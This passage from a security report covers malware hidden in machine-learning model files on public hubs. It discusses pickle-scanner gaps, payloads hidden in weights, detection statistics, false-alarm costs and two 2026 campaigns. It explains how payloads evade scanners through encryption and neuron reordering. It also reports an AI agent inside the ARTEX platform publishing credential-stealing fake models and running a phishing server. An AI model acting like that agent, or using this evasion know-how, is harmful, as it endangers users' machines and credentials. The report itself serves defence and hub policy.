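The pickle data inside was also broken, but the malicious instructions came before the damaged part, so Python would run the malware before stopping with an error. Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used for pickle files, could not process the damaged file properly and did not mark it as unsafe.

Later in 2025 JFrog disclosed three more flaws in Picklescan. Two arose because the scanner failed to scan unusual files that PyTorch would still load, and the third let a file call dangerous functions that the blocklist should have covered. The developers fixed all three, but the same kind of mistake can recur whenever a scanner and a loader use different code to read a file.

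The safer rule is to treat any file as unsafe if a scanner cannot read all of it. A few publishers would have to repair a damaged file and upload it again, but this is a small inconvenience, since a damaged model is of little use.

Running several scanners helps only if they check for different things. If they all examine pickle instructions and none analyses ordinary Python code, a malicious script packaged with the model will get past all of them.

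### Searching the weights for known malware

Wang and colleagues' detection method compares a model's bytes with those of a known malware sample. It works because long matches almost never occur by chance. The scanner must first extract the bytes that could contain malware, because they may not be next to each other in the file. After half substitution, for instance, the file contains at most two consecutive bytes of malware.

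In VGG-16, joining up the last two bytes of every weight gives a sequence of some 276 million bytes. If those bytes behave like random ones, the chance that a particular eight-byte string appears somewhere in the sequence is

276,000,000 / 2^64,

or about one in 67 billion. Finding a distinctive eight-byte piece of malware would therefore be close to proof. The piece must not be a string of zeros, because a 32-bit file that somebody made from a bfloat16 model has zeros in the last two bytes of every weight.

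An attacker can defeat the comparison by encrypting or compressing the payload. The scanner also needs a sample of the payload and has to know which bytes the attacker used, so the method is most useful after an attack has become public, when a hub wants to find other models carrying the same payload.

### Statistical tests

A defender without a sample can look for weights with an unlikely distribution. Fast substitution is easy to detect this way because it sets the first byte of every weight it uses to one of two values. Wang and colleagues describe a neuron with 2,049 parameters in which 62.65 per cent, or about 1,284, started with one of those bytes before any tampering, whereas all 2,049 would after fast substitution.

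Fast substitution also changes the weights' magnitudes. Before tampering, 97 of the neuron's 2,048 connection weights were smaller than 0.001 in absolute value. Afterward, none can be smaller than about 0.0078. A program could search a whole model for neurons with no small weights in far less time than training takes.

To detect half substitution, the defender has to examine the last two bytes of each weight. In a network trained with 32-bit numbers, these bytes look almost random, and each of the 256 possible values makes up about 0.4 per cent of them. Byte values in programs are less evenly distributed. If a tenth of a payload's bytes were zeros, a million bytes would contain 100,000 zeros, compared with an expected 3,900 or so in a million of these bytes from a clean model, with a standard deviation of 62.

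Encryption also hides a payload from byte-frequency tests, because the encrypted bytes look random, like the low-order bits they replace. Wood and Stringer cite this randomness as one reason neural networks appeal to attackers. A payload is easier to detect where the clean bits are predictable. For example, when a bfloat16 model is copied to 32-bit format, the two low-order bytes of each weight should be zero.

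### Trained detectors

Gilkarov and Dubin have also trained classifiers to recognise infected models. In *Model X-Ray*, published in 2024, they converted a model's weights into an image and used few-shot learning, which trains a classifier from very few examples. Their method needed only six training models, compared with 40,000 in earlier work. It consistently detected payloads at embedding rates down to 25 per cent, and in some cases down to 6 per cent. Earlier detectors had worked only at rates of 50 to 100 per cent.

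These rates appear to measure how much of the available low-order space the payload fills. They cannot be shares of the model's total size, because a payload at 100 per cent would leave no model. In the last two bytes of each VGG-16 parameter, 6 per cent would be about 16.6 megabytes and 25 per cent about 69 megabytes. Most of the malware samples in the *EvilModel* and MaleficNet experiments were smaller than that. An attacker who hid a small payload in a large model could stay well below the rates at which the detector has proved reliable, unless the defender tested each part of the model separately.

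More encouragingly, classifiers trained on one kind of hiding also detected spread-spectrum payloads, which disturb the weights differently. This matters because a hub cannot know which method the next attacker will choose. But the researchers chose the attacks in advance. A harder and more realistic test would involve an attacker who had the detector and adjusted the payload until it passed.

### Payloads that leave no statistical trace

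Wood and Stringer argue that if an attacker scrambles a payload with a secret key and stores it in the order of a model's neurons, as in PermaNet, no statistical test can distinguish that model from an ordinary one. The scrambled payload looks like random bits to anyone without the key.

Training usually starts from random weights, and the training procedure treats the neurons in a layer alike, so a clean layer of n neurons is equally likely to have any of its n! orders. If the scrambled message is also equally likely to select any order, clean and infected layers follow exactly the same distribution.

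A detector has to flag some set of orders as suspicious. If A is the number of orders in that set, then

chance of flagging a clean layer = A / n! = chance of flagging an infected layer.

There is no difference between infected and clean layers for a detector to learn, so one that catches 90 per cent of infected layers would also raise a false alarm on 90 per cent of clean ones. Training it on more examples would not help.

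In practice the guarantee depends on the encryption, since anyone with the key could read the message. It also covers only the order of the neurons, so a scanner might still find the extraction routine.

The argument also assumes that the defender has no earlier copy of the model. Fine-tuning and quantisation normally leave the neurons in their original places. If an attacker passes off the infected file as a modified version of a trusted model, a hub that has the original could match the neurons of the two models and notice that somebody had reordered them. This would justify asking the publisher for an explanation, but it would not show whether the new order carries a message, because a cautious user might have shuffled the model as a defence. If the model is entirely new, the hub has nothing to compare it with, but it could shuffle the neurons itself and destroy any message in their order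 without detecting it.

### The problem of rare events

Even a detector that is nearly always right can produce mostly false alarms when almost everything it examines is harmless. Düzgün found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories. If a hub scanned those repositories with a detector that caught all five and wrongly flagged only one clean model in a thousand, it would get about 3,273 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 656 would be real.

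In general, if p is the share of models that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

There may well be more malicious models than Düzgün's rules could find, so the table also shows the result for 500 malicious models. The table assumes that the detector catches all of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms, 5 malicious models | Real alarms, 500 malicious models |
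|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,273 | 0.15% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 | 13% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 60% | 99% |

Investigating 3,273 alarms at 20 minutes each would take one person about 27 working weeks, and new uploads would add more alarms in the meantime. A reviewer who had seen hundreds of false alarms in a row might also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

It is also hard to show that a detector is accurate enough. If it raises no false alarms on 3,000 clean models, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million clean models, which is nearly the whole hub. Public hubs may contain no models with malicious payloads in their weights, in which case every alarm for such a payload would be false.

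A second detector could reduce the number of alarms. If it also had a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, both would flag only about three clean repositories. Real detectors are unlikely to be so independent, since both might well flag a clean model that has an unusual architecture or number format.

How a hub responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Deleting 3,273 harmless models because of false alarms would be unacceptable, but quantising or reordering a copy of each would do little harm. A hub could treat every model this way and skip detection, provided it kept the signed originals.

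Some checks look for things that legitimate files almost never contain, such as an executable program after the last tensor in a GGUF file. These checks raise so few false alarms that a person can examine every result.

### The ARTEX models

JFrog concluded with high confidence that the AI agent behind the fake models of November 2026 was running inside ARTEX. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX as an AI-powered security-testing platform that criminals increasingly use. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent in the Hugging Face case.

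According to ThreatRoundup's report on JFrog's research, a new account published a supposed Llama model on 24 November with files containing a program that steals credentials. The attacker had set up three ways to run it. The model's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would load if the user had allowed remote code. Two pickle files contained the same program, and a malicious chat template provided the third way. PyTorch's default settings would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers' restricted handling of templates would have blocked the chat template, but neither protects a user who has agreed to run the model's Python code.

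Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine during a test. It sent what it found there, including the agent's OpenAI key and a database password, to a Hugging Face repository. From this, JFrog learned that the agent used GPT-5.4 and was also running a phishing server.

The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how software loads a tokenizer. Five hours after the first model, the attacker returned under a new name with a supposed Mistral model that had no weights. The pickle files were gone too, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The Python code searched for credentials and settings that suggest the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

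A pickle scanner could have caught the first model but had nothing to examine in the second. A much simpler check would have caught the second. Before a repository goes online, hubs should review it if it claims to contain a language model but has no weights and asks to run its own Python code. Some legitimate repositories have no weights because they hold only a tokenizer or settings, but few of those need to run their own code.

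The attacker could get past this check by adding a genuine set of weights. A hub would then have to analyse the Python code or run it in isolation, looking for behaviour that loading a model doesn't require, such as reading a server's credentials and sending them elsewhere. The program also contained a token with write access to the attacker's Hugging Face account, which a scanner that searches uploads for exposed passwords and keys might have detected.

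### The Qwen2 mining campaign

A less sophisticated campaign that began in September 2026 had many more downloads. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models, to attract people who run models on servers with graphics processors.

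The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. Some other versions also gave the attacker remote control. As with ARTEX, the code ran only if the user had allowed the repository to run its own Python files.

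Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the malicious Python code. According to Antipov, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognise what the code would do. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of the attack through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account.

After Pluto Security's reports, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the related accounts. The attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. One later version of the malware could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run a model, and take over the server.

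The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many servers the attacker reached. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

The check for missing weights would have caught the most downloaded repository here as well. To catch the others, the hub would have needed to analyse the code. Verifying the uploaders could have shown that these accounts had no connection with Qwen's developers, but users who only wanted a tiny model for testing might have downloaded one anyway, because they expected it to come from a volunteer.

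Comparing new uploads with removed ones would have made it harder for the attacker to return. When Antipov's article appeared, a copy of the main repository was still available from another account. Hubs could share the hashes of files they have removed and block exact copies automatically, with practically no false alarms. This would also have caught the timdedid copy on Ollama. Changing a file slightly gives it a new hash, so scanners should also look for distinctive code that the attacker is likely to reuse.

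### What strict checks would cost publishers

Verified identities would make it harder for a banned attacker to return under a new name, but a criminal can still use a stolen identity or take over a verified account. Honest researchers may also need to stay anonymous because their government or employer would object to their research, or because they have to submit papers without revealing who wrote them. A hub that demanded identity documents would also have to store them safely, a serious challenge for a company that AI agents hacked earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker notes.

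Strict scanning burdens people with unusual models most. A large company can assign somebody to deal with a false alarm or call its contact at the hub, but a student whose model disappears the day before a deadline may have nobody to call. Publishers of new architectures also tend to need their own Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined such code on five hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. They write that hubs became central to machine learning because developers can easily share and adapt models there, but that this flexibility also lets untrusted code run when somebody loads a model.

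Outside scanners can also spread files further than their owners intended. HiddenLayer analyzed repositories connected with the intrusion at Hugging Face and found that the hub had sent all the repositories' files to VirusTotal, where paying researchers could still obtain them. This access helps researchers investigate attacks, but someone who uploads a confidential model by mistake may be unable to withdraw every copy.

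A hub could limit these drawbacks by applying stricter checks to files that can run code. An anonymous user could publish safetensors weights for a known architecture immediately. A pickle file or a custom Python script would have to wait for a full scan, and for a human review if the account was new. Verified publishers could publish such files without waiting, but the hub would still scan them in case an attacker had taken over the account. This rule would have delayed both autumn campaigns without affecting most anonymous research. It would not stop a payload hidden in the weights, but the hub could make such a payload unusable by offering a quantised or reordered copy as the default download.
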